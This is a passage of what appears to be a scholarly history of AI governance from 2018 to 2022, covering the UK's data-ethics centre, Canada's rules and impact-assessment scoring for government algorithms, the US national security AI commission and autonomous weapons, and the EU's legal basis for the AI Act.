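A long-term catastrophe had little chance of ranking highly. The three-year limit made it unlikely by definition, and when panel members thought two risks equally likely, they had to choose the one whose effects would come sooner. Multiplying likelihood by impact made a high ranking even less likely, since a risk with a likelihood score of 5 and the maximum impact score of 100 would get 500, while a risk with 50 on both would get 2,500. The Centre warned that its scores were relative, so a score of 0 meant only that panel members had consistently ranked a risk last. The product of two such scores therefore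 does not measure expected harm.

Such a risk would first have had to get onto a sector's list. Staff defined risks by how an organisation used AI in a particular setting, and nobody could add one after the survey started, though panel members could raise others in the workshops. The Barometer had an "AI safety" category, whose examples were dangerous driverless cars, sudden market crashes caused by trading software, and facial recognition that fails in poor light. It also included large-scale disinformation that AI makes possible, which does depend on what a model can do. Cyberattacks appeared mainly as a threat that would do more damage as organisations came to rely on AI.

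The Centre acknowledged these limits, calling the Barometer a first, experimental version with a near-future focus and promising to work on longer-term issues through a new "Futures function" in 2020. Three years is also a reasonable period for advice to ministers, who rarely stay in one post for longer. But the Barometer's five sector lists had no obvious place for large general-purpose models, and in April 2023, less than three years after it came out, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on them.

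### From ethics to adoption

By 2021 the Centre's annual budget had grown to £4.5 million, and its managers wanted to help organisations apply ethical principles rather than write more. They chose three priorities: data sharing, innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance (independent checks that buyers can use to judge whether a system works as it should). The Futures function was not among them. DCMS confirmed the new direction that September, and the Centre tied each priority to the government's National Data Strategy in *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021).

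The Centre described assurance as a way to give companies the confidence to adopt AI, and as an industry in which Britain could lead. Its first partners were working on driverless cars and recruitment software. Assurance could have led to tests of the most capable models, since someone who checks whether a system is safe to buy might reasonably ask what else it can do. But the Centre evidently did not make those models a priority, even though its new advisory board included Jack Clark, who understood them and had just helped to found Anthropic, a company concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

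The Centre never received the legal status that DCMS had promised. In June 2018 DCMS wanted to establish the Centre by statute "as soon as possible", calling this critical to its independence, but in November the department decided to wait until after a trial period. A statute could have given the Centre the right to request information, and would have made it harder to close. The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology absorbed the Centre in 2023.

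The department closed the advisory board on 9 September 2023 without a public announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. The board had lasted through four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. A former member said anonymously that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing", that the Office for AI had also struggled for attention, and that its white papers had been repeatedly delayed. The department replied that the members' fixed terms had ended and that it now preferred to draw on a wider group of experts.

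The same former member thought the prime minister's office had turned to existential risks to avoid the difficult details of how organisations were already using AI. The member had just lost a position, and a government can work on both existential risks and current uses, but the timing gives this view some support. In the same month, the government announced an advisory board for its taskforce on the most advanced models. The taskforce's initial funding was more than twenty times the Centre's annual budget in 2021.

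In February 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which the government said described its mission more accurately (UK government, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2024). A minister later told Parliament that the remit had not changed with the name, though the Centre's functions had evolved since 2018 (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). The new name dropped the word "ethics" and was close to the Office for AI's original mission of responsible uptake.

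The department split up the unit in January 2025. Staff who advised public bodies joined the Government Digital Service, those working on assurance went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the team that studied public attitudes moved to Digital Inclusion. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) does not name a team to take over the Centre's original task of looking for gaps in the rules.

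## Rules for the state's own algorithms, 2018 to 2022

In 2021 Britain published the transparency standard that grew out of the data-ethics centre's review of bias. Canada had already placed much stricter rules on its own departments. Both governments acted before they had any law on what private companies did with AI.

### Why governments started with themselves

A central ministry can usually give orders to other departments without asking the legislature. In Canada this power belongs to the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets the rules for running the federal government. The board issued its rules on algorithms in 2019 under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, which gives it general power over administration. Rules for private companies needed a new law, and the innovation minister introduced a bill on AI in June 2022. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary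 session ended in January 2025.

The harms were also easy to see, because the victims had letters and case numbers and could complain to their elected representatives. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. When the state reviewed about 22,000 cases decided by the software alone, it found that 93 percent were wrong. From 2016, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with an average of their yearly income, which made people with irregular work appear to owe money. The government later conceded that this was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to repay 721 million Australian dollars.

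Administrative law already had standards that officials could use to judge such systems. A person refused a benefit can generally expect notice, a chance to respond, reasons and a way to appeal. Departments also stood to gain from checking their software. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper on the design of the Canadian system, lists evidence of due diligence and possibly reduced liability for the institution among the merits of an assessment.

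### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

TheIreasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the board's staff, runs the policy. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) gives the rules as they stood two years after they took effect. Departments had until April 2020 to comply, and the rules covered systems they developed or bought after that date.

The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in making an "administrative decision", which is one made under legal powers that affects somebody's rights, privileges or interests. It therefore covers a simple program that scores visa applications but not a far more capable model that drafts speeches. At first the directive applied only to services for people outside the government. It excluded test systems and national security systems.

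Before a system went live, the senior official in charge of the programme had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigned the system to one of four impact levels. At every level, the official had to have the data tested for bias, monitor results, consult lawyers, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish the assessment. A department that bought proprietary software had to make sure the government could access and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case.

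Other duties depended on the level:

| | Level I: little or no impact | Level II: moderate | Level III: high | Level IV: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published account of how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
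| Explanation | General, for common results | To anyone refused a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Backup plan | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The levels rise with the effect on the rights, health or economic interests of people and communities, and on ecosystems. Level I effects are brief and reversible, and Level IV effects are permanent. The idea of levels came from the law, which already required fairer procedures for more important decisions. The Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allowed, but the directive set no fixed penalty for any particular breach.

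### Scoring a benefits system

Canada's Employment Insurance programme pays people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit, and this has produced about 300,000 cases a year since 2013. Employment and Social Development Canada built a machine-learning model to sort old claims by whether the benefit rate would rise, fall or stay the same. Officers could then close the "no change" cases and work on the others. The ministry gave the system 30 points in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

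The maximum was apparently 126, the figure in the 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The points break down as follows:

| Area | Main reasons for the points | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Service would be slow without the system | 2 | 27 |
| System | Not scored | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | Neither secret nor hard to explain | 0 | 6 |
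| Decision | Concerns social assistance | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | Partial automation; small, brief, reversible effects | 9 | 42 |
| Data | Personal information, several sources, links to other computer systems | 18 | 44 |
| Total | | 30 | 126 |

Thirty points out of 126 is about 24 percent, which put the model in Level I (0 to 25 percent). The ministry also earned 29 of 46 points, or 63 percent, for safeguards such as keeping an audit trail and letting officers override the model. That was below the 80 percent at which a department may take 15 percent off its risk score, so the score stayed at 30. As a Level I system, the model needed no outside review, notice to claimants or special training for staff.

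Employment and Social Development Canada had earlier assessed a nearly identical system and answered yes when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points to its score. For the newer system, the department answered no. A yes would have raised its score to 33 points, or 26 percent, and put it in Level II. The earlier system had reached Level II with only 27 points, under an older version of the questionnaire.

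The ministry also judged for itself how much harm a mistake would do. It reported that the model identified "no change" claims with 90 percent accuracy. In the earlier assessment, it estimated that a claimant wrongly placed in that group would lose a median of 300 dollars and an average of 900. It rated the economic impact as little or none in both assessments, although 900 dollars is a lot of money to someone out of work. To explain why the newer system would hardly affect people's rights, it pasted in a paragraph about reducing the backlog. Under the Secretariat's instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the fewest points, which makes low scores even easier to get.

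The discount for safeguards can matter more than any one answer. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department, scored 54 on another system, and its 38 safeguard points reduced that to 46. Both scores fall in Level II on the 126-point scale. But a system with 70 points would drop from Level III to Level II after the discount, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The discount rewards departments for building safeguards early, but in such a case it removes the requirement for a human decision, which might catch failures in the other safeguards.

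### How well did departments comply?

Veterans Affairs Canada uses software to decide whether some veterans are eligible for treatment coverage. According to the department's *Mental Health Benefits*, since October 2022 an automated system has granted temporary coverage to veterans who apply for disability benefits for certain mental health conditions. It checks for details such as military service and a signature, and can approve a veteran the same day. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* gives 9 December 2022 as the release date of the department's assessment, about two months after the system started.

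That delay did not break the rules, because the directive at the time set no deadline for publication. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of release among the problems to fix. According to the later text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, amendments in April 2023 required departments to publish before a system went live. Departments also had to test the model itself for bias, as well as its data, and publish the outside reviews or a summary of them.

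The amendments also widened the directive's scope, which had been limited to external services. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* reported that internal reviewers had warned that the rules were too narrow and could damage public trust. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers about 97 institutions. It still doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, whose decisions affect nearly every adult, because of the agency's own statute.

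The Secretariat was responsible for overseeing compliance, but for years it did not know how many systems there were. Global News (2025) reported that Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official, said there was no "full and complete list" of the government's AI. The Treasury Board published a first register on 28 November 2025. In *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat promoted it as a source of public information and a way to plan, avoid duplication and work more efficiently.

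*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on the register. They came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations, and departments used 86 percent of them internally. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Entries rarely explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes, and many did not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classification where errors are certain to happen. The paper studied the descriptions rather than the systems, so its findings are evidence about what departments disclosed, and a department may train its staff well without mentioning it.

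The fields listed for the register include the vendor and the source of the data, but not whether the department had completed an impact assessment. Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, had suggested linking register entries to these assessments. She wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's portal, "and some are". Without that link, an outsider cannot easily tell a system that did not need an assessment from one whose department never completed one.

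### New York, New Zealand, the United States and Britain

New York City tried first, with less success. Councilman James Vacca wanted agencies to publish the source code of software that made decisions about residents. The council instead passed a law, in force from January 2018, that created a task force to recommend procedures. Officials from the mayor's office led the task force. The law did not require agencies to disclose proprietary information or follow the recommendations. In April 2019 two task force members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the council that the city had not given them the information they needed about its systems. The task force reported that November, and the mayor created a post for an algorithms officer. In 2023 the state comptroller audited the city and concluded that it still had no effective framework for governing AI.

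In July 2020, New Zealand's statistics agency, Stats NZ, whose head is also the Government Chief Data Steward, launched the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment that more than twenty agencies signed. They promised to explain how algorithms informed their decisions, manage bias, consult the people affected, including Māori, and keep human oversight. Stats NZ had no power to punish an agency that broke these promises. Each agency rated its own risks, using a matrix of likelihood and impact to decide where the charter should apply. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the first year and found that the charter had wide support, but that some agencies were unsure how to apply it and wanted more guidance.

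In the United States, President Trump's order of 3 December 2020 set out nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI and required agencies to publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The budget office was responsible for policy guidance, and a council of agencies' chief information officers for the format of the inventories. The order excluded defence and national security systems, research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho found in 2022 that roughly half or more of the agencies had not filed an inventory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses, but 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors.

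The inventories improved enough that in July 2025 the same auditors could use them to show that generative AI projects at eleven agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. By then, Congress had required the inventory by law.

The Central Digital and Data Office, a unit of the Cabinet Office, published Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Standard in November 2021. Public bodies that followed it filled in a template explaining what an algorithm did, why they used it, what data went into it and how people oversaw it. The standard was voluntary until 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the public website had held only 33 records that January.

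The British figure is evidence that authority over other departments doesn't guarantee results. Departments were slow to comply even after ministers had made disclosure compulsory. Canada's Treasury Board had authority from the start and still had no complete list six years later. An order to departments probably needs staff to check compliance, and a central office whose main job is budgets or websites may have few to spare.

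### What governments learned from regulating themselves

Governments were late to make inventories of their own algorithms, although this should logically have come first. New York's task force had to propose rules for systems it could not see, and Canada assessed systems one by one for years before anyone tried to count them. The delay may be because making an inventory is dull work that embarrasses departments and saves no money directly.

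Officials learned from impact assessments to match safeguards to the stakes, and they could revise the method with experience. By May 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had expanded the questionnaire from 51 risk questions to 65 and raised the maximum score to 169. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists new questions, including whether the algorithm keeps learning during use, what share of clients it will affect, and whether criminals might exploit it. But departments still fill in the form themselves, so it records their opinion of their own project.

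Human review was the most popular safeguard and perhaps the weakest. Ben Green, an American researcher, examined 41 policies for human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect, and that they defer to the software or override it for bad reasons. He also thought that promising oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. This is a serious objection to Canada's Level III, where the human decision is the main protection. Still, a named official who makes the final decision gives a claimant somebody to appeal against, even if the official is a poor judge of the software.

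### A model that no department buys

Suppose that in 2021 a Canadian department had bought a language model that could help a novice attack a power grid. The directive would not have applied if staff used the model to draft documents. If they used it to summarise an applicant's file for an officer, the department would have had to assess it, but the level would have depended on what the applicant stood to lose, and the scoring would not have measured what else the model could do. The same model could have been at Level I in one office and outside the rules in another.

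The questionnaire also required departments to consider effects on whole communities and on ecosystems, and the objective of the amended directive refers to risks to Canadian society. But departments assessed these as effects of "the decision", and some harms do not come from a decision about anybody. If thousands of people use a chatbot to write convincing frauds, or a developer loses control of a system during research, there is no applicant to notify and no decision to appeal, so the standards that made administrative law so convenient hardly apply.

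This supports the prediction that bodies in charge of AI policy describe its risks as problems their existing powers can address, though legal limits also explain part of it. The Treasury Board had no authority to regulate private companies, and CIFAR, which ran Canada's national AI strategy, could only give grants.

As a customer, the state had some leverage over developers. The Treasury Board already required access to vendors' software for audits, and a government worried about advanced models could have made safety tests a condition of sale. A company that wanted the contract might have agreed, but the condition would not have applied if the company kept its most capable model for its own research.

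## Defence and security bodies, 2018 to 2022: what they asked about AI

Canada's Treasury Board could attach conditions to the software it bought, but defence ministries have far more experience of buying dangerous equipment. They also employ people with security clearances, some of whom plan for hypothetical wars. If business ministries neglected catastrophic AI risk because their job was to promote growth, officials whose job is to prevent disaster should have given it more attention. Armed forces and their advisers are a fairer test of this than China's cyberspace regulator, which also had a security mission but mostly monitored public opinion.

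### A commission with room for the question

In the late 1980s the American military developed AI software for planning transport, but according to Harvard University's Belfer Center, AI was not a strategic priority for the military until 2017. That April the Pentagon started Project Maven to bring machine learning into its work faster. In August 2018 Congress used the annual defence act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

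NSCAI's mandate, set out in *The Final Report*, was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. Its *Letter from the Executive Director* describes the mission as maintaining the American advantage in AI.

Congress left room for other questions. The commission had to study the risks of military AI, including "escalation dynamics", as The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* explains. It also had to consider how AI might evolve and how to manage it. The legal definition of AI included systems "designed to think or act like a human". The commissioners could have written at length about AGI within their remit.

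Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, an arrangement that President Trump questioned in a signing statement (White House, 2018). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business. At least two commissioners knew the arguments about long-term risk. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had organised a 2009 meeting of AI researchers on the subject, and Jason Matheny had worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

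The commission was also new and temporary. It had no industry to license and no annual budget to defend, so Allison's account of organisational routines applies to it less well than to a ministry, though its members presumably brought some habits.

### One paragraph on general AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Half of the report's sixteen chapters dealt with defence, intelligence and the government's own use of AI, and the other half with technology competition. Schmidt said that "to win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

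NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) told the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025. It urged the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in making chips. It also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president, and an academy to train digital specialists for the government. It described delay as dangerous because people could not stop drone swarms or automated cyberattacks without AI of their own, and called trying to do so "an invitation to disaster".

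NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) gave general AI one paragraph in a background section. The commission thought breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but wanted the United States to work towards them. It expected general AI to have an enormous effect on security and did not mention that people might lose control of it. By March the commission had improved the passage by acknowledging that general AI could be dangerous and calling for research on aligning AI with human values.

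Testing and reliability were still a small part of the commission's work. Its January draft had four pages on them, nine on autonomous weapons and at least 47 on technology competition. Page counts are a crude measure, since a short passage can lead to a large programme. But the commission attached budgets, deadlines and draft laws to many of its competition proposals, while its advice on AGI was to watch the field and fund research.

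*Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, warned the commission that political and military incentives could favour speed over safety. It called for the Pentagon to reward people who found faults in its systems. It also urged intelligence forecasters to pay particular attention to AGI because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty", and criticised an official 2017 forecast for treating AI more as a jobs issue than a security issue.

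However, the request about AGI was a single sentence on the thirteenth page, after pandemics, climate change, arms races and diplomacy. This is surprising, because all three organisations worried about advanced AI. They may have expected the commissioners to stop reading if they said more, which would be a case of Friedrich's "anticipated reactions". Or they may have thought, in the first year of Covid-19, that a pandemic was the better example of a neglected danger.

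### Testing as a condition of adoption

NSCAI wrote in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that AI systems often fail at the limits of their abilities, that those limits are hard to predict, and that opponents can attack the systems. The commission judged the methods for testing older military equipment inadequate for AI and called for an entirely new kind of testing. It also wanted monitoring that could catch errors during operation, and a full-time official responsible for these matters in every important security agency. Only the Defense Department had such an official. In the other agencies, employees did the job part-time and as volunteers.

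The commission justified all this mainly by arguing that leaders would not adopt unreliable systems, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. A business ministry could have made the same argument about customers. The commission also said that officials should be able to fix critical flaws in time to prevent disasters, so adoption was not its only reason.

The commission was thinking mainly of systems that security agencies planned to use, though some of the research it wanted would also help with loss of control over AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) took up the call for new methods, but its subject was testing in the US Air Force. Neither body proposed that the government test a private laboratory's most capable model before anyone bought it.

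### Who decides to use force

NSCAI came closest to asking about catastrophe in its chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. The commission judged that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if they were properly designed and tested and a human authorised their use. They might also spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately.

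The commission thought that once a commander had authorised an attack on a group of targets, the weapon could complete the remaining steps without a human approving each one. How often a person should check on it depended on the surroundings, so a weapon operating for a long time in a city would need more frequent authorisation than one under the sea, where there are fewer people and conditions are more predictable. The commission trusted the Pentagon's existing rules, above all a 2012 directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under that directive, senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before its development begins and again before the military fields it.

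The commission was less confident about what would happen when several countries had such weapons. The weapons might malfunction, interact in untested ways or misread one another's signals, and fighting at machine speed would leave little time to de-escalate. War games at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the American military, had already produced unintended escalation like this. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* identified this as the only area where the commission expressed concern about rapid weaponisation.

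The commission's firmest proposal was that only people should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to say so publicly and to press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commission thought they would still help, since a country has less reason to automate its own launch decisions if it believes its rivals have kept humans in charge. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system for automating launches. Chinese representatives at unofficial talks had been reluctant to promise that their government would match the American position.

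The commission's proposal was meant to prevent a global catastrophe involving AI, namely accidental nuclear war. Defence officials had studied that danger since the 1950s, so the commission did not need to persuade anyone that it was a matter for the Pentagon.

### The Joint AI Center and the British strategy

The Pentagon created its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to get AI into use across the armed forces. According to CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, the center emphasised accelerating, scaling and synchronising the department's AI work, with a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety". Its first projects included predicting when helicopters would need repairs and mapping wildfires. That year's defence act required a senior Pentagon official to develop ethical and legal policies for AI and to complete a study of the technology's future within a year (Inside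 Global Tech, *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context*, 2018).

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, which the center helped put into practice. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant that people must be able to disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaved in unintended ways. This principle was the closest of the five to the concern about loss of control, and it was stronger than anything American civilian agencies then required of companies.

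But the principles applied only to the Pentagon's own AI. The advisory board that drafted them, which Schmidt also chaired, wanted each system to have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" and engineers to test it within that domain. This is good advice for a program that finds tanks in photographs, but it is harder to follow with a general-purpose model. The center asked how quickly the armed forces could adopt AI and whether it would work. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a larger office for data and AI with much the same job.

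Britain's Ministry of Defence published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy in June 2022. The ministry wanted to become the most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation of its size, and it set up a Defence AI Centre to help the armed forces use the technology. In an accompanying policy, it adopted its own five principles, including human responsibility, reliability and the reduction of bias and harm. It also ruled out weapons that identify and attack targets without suitable human involvement.

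The ministry also promised that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That commitment deals with an extreme risk, but again one inside the ministry's own command structure. In the national AI strategy of 2021, the government had planned to work with defence and security bodies on catastrophic risks later. The defence strategy could not give the ministry legal power to inspect a private company's models, and ministers did not ask Parliament for that power.

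### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty restricting arms that cause needless suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. According to NSCAI, they have asked whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, and whether new measures are needed to keep an appropriate degree of human control over the use of force.

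Delegates to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons in 2019, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They did not agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and any government could block a treaty because the convention works by consensus. In December 2021 they again failed to start treaty negotiations.

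The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that any treaty would be unclear without an agreed definition of these weapons, and that inspectors could verify compliance only by reading the code inside other countries' weapons, which no military would allow. It also expected Russia and China to break a treaty that democracies would keep. Supporters of a ban could answer that governments have agreed to other treaties that were hard to verify, and that a rule can discourage a weapon even if some countries break it.

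Neither side had much reason to bring up AGI, because the convention is about weapons. AI becomes relevant when it chooses whom to attack, and a model that its developers could not control would not qualify merely because it was dangerous. Later research on AI weapons has kept to much the same scope. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) identifies their new risks as escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings and weaker human oversight. Negotiators and researchers who start from weapons both seem to arrive at these questions.

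### Mission or belief?

One reading of this record is that security bodies, like business ministries, ask the questions their mission rewards. Their staff gain from faster adoption, reliable equipment and lawful attacks, and lose if a rival gets ahead. Acting on a warning about AGI might have required the United States to slow its own laboratories, an awkward recommendation for a commission on maintaining the American advantage. On this reading, even officials who take danger seriously ask about a particular danger only if they regard it as their responsibility. Unlike civil contingency planners, none of these bodies had to prepare for disasters of every kind.

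The nuclear proposal is some evidence that uncertainty alone can't explain why the commission did so little about loss of control. The commission wanted presidents to act even though no AI system had ever started a nuclear war and nobody could calculate the probability that one would. A reasonable objection is that a government could have connected existing software to its missiles in 2021, whereas loss of control over AGI required a system that nobody knew how to build.

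The other reading starts from that objection. The commission thought general AI was decades away, and the White House's 2016 review, in which military and intelligence agencies took part, had concluded the same. If science offices, business ministries and armed forces all neglected the same question, this shared belief explains it better than their different missions do. Even the commission's critics mostly had other complaints. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* attacked it for encouraging an arms race with China. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, interviewed by Hendrix in *AI and National Security* (2021), thought the commission had left six of its premises unexamined, but her subject was how militaries fight with technology.

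On the first reading, disbelief was the main obstacle, so security bodies should have started asking about loss of control once they believed AGI might be near. On the second, their mission mattered more, so they should have asked how to get AGI first. In November 2024 the top recommendation of another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, was a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission did not recommend any work on AI safety. This fits the second reading, because the commission's job was to study competition with China and it treated AGI as part of that competition once it believed in it.

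But in late 2022 the US State Department ordered a report on advanced AI. The report warned that the technology could lead to human extinction through weaponisation and loss of control, according to Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. At least one security body had therefore begun to pay for work on these risks before the period ended. The contract was small, and the conclusions were those of the company that wrote the report, not of the department. The office responsible for the contract worked on stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its staff were used to technologies that are dangerous whoever has them.

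Security bodies therefore seem to have been silent about AGI before 2022 mostly because their officials didn't think it was coming. Their mission explains more of what they asked afterwards, but "security" is too broad a term for it. Officials who compete with China and officials who try to stop the spread of weapons can both think that AGI is coming, but only the second group has a professional reason to hope that nobody builds it too soon.

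## The European Union, 2018 to 2022: AI as a matter of the single market

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a broad law on AI, relying mainly on the EU's power to keep a single market working. The EU could not have based the law on national security, which its treaties leave to the member states, and it has no general power over dangerous technologies. Relying on the single-market power affected what the law could treat as a risk, as did the choice of department to write the law.

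### What Article 114 allows

The EU can act only where its member states have given it the power in a treaty, whereas a national parliament can usually legislate on any subject its constitution doesn't rule out. This principle is called conferral. Every EU law rests on a particular treaty article, known as its legal basis. The treaties do not mention AI, so the EU has regulated it mainly through its power over the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely, as Branka Marušić (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, explains in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU*.

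Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that the single market works better. If Germany required one kind of brake in lifts and Italy another, a manufacturer would have to build two versions, and a common rule would let it sell the same lift throughout the EU. Almost any subject qualifies if differing rules on it get in the way of trade. Parliament and a large majority of governments can pass such a law without unanimous consent. Once it passes, a member state can keep or add stricter rules on the same matter only on narrow grounds.

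An official who wanted to legislate against catastrophic risk would have found little help elsewhere in the treaties. Article 196, on disasters, lets the EU support national civil protection but forbids it to harmonise national laws. Article 352, which fills gaps in the EU's powers, requires every government to agree. AI also has no European treaty of its own like Euratom, which has covered nuclear power since the 1950s.

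### Ashtrays, parasols and the limits of the market power

In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship under what is now Article 114. Germany asked the Court of Justice to annul the ban, arguing that it was a health law presented as a market law. The treaty at the time forbade the EU to harmonise national health laws. Shops could still advertise tobacco where they sold it, but this was only 2 percent of the industry's advertising spending. Germany therefore argued that the EU had abolished most of the advertising trade it claimed to be helping. Britain, which supported the ban, replied that judges could not sensibly decide which of a law's aims mattered most.

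The Court of Justice (2000) sided with Germany, holding that the article gives the EU no "general power to regulate the internal market". A law must genuinely aim to improve the market, and differences between national rules that might in theory obstruct trade are not enough to justify one. The EU may act before obstacles appear, but only if they are likely and the law is designed to prevent them. If the EU instead justifies a law as a remedy for unfair competition between firms in different countries, the distortion must be appreciable.

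The judges then found that a common ban on tobacco advertising in magazines could have been lawful, because magazines cross borders and countries were tightening their laws on such advertising. But banning it on café ashtrays and parasols did nothing to help trade in those goods. The EU had also failed to guarantee that products meeting its rules could circulate freely. In its own summary, *The Court Annuls the Directive on the Advertising and Sponsorship of Tobacco* (2000), the Court explained that a partial ban would have been possible. The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

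The Court accepted part of Britain's argument. Once a law meets the market conditions, public health may be "a decisive factor" in its content. Legislators can therefore act mainly out of fear of cancer, or of AI, provided that they also remove an obstacle to trade.

The table applies this test to the Commission's 2021 proposal and to a rule the Commission did not propose, which would require developers to report the training of very capable models.

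| The Court's question | The 2021 proposal | A duty to report training |
|---|---|---|
| Are differing national rules likely to obstruct trade? | Probably, since some countries were considering rules on AI | Hard to show, since no member state was known to be planning one |
| Would the law prevent the obstacle? | Yes, through common rules and free circulation for systems that met them | Only if countries would otherwise have imposed different duties |
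| Does each ban help trade, or stop people evading a rule that does? | Doubtful for the ban on social scoring by governments | No ban involved, but the model might never be for sale |
| If the aim is fair competition, is the distortion appreciable? | Plausible, since the cost of compliance would differ by country | Plausible if one country acted alone |
| May safety or rights be the main motive? | Yes, if the law meets the market conditions | Yes, on the same terms |

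The evidence of likely obstacles was adequate but not overwhelming. A German government commission had proposed five levels of regulation for algorithms in 2019, while Denmark and Malta had only voluntary labels or certificates. But the Court had become fairly easy to satisfy. Marušić notes that in a 2015 case about seal products, the Court let the EU describe the general situation without identifying which countries' rules caused the problem. Slater, in *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited*, reports that critics had often accused the Court of granting an unlimited power to regulate.

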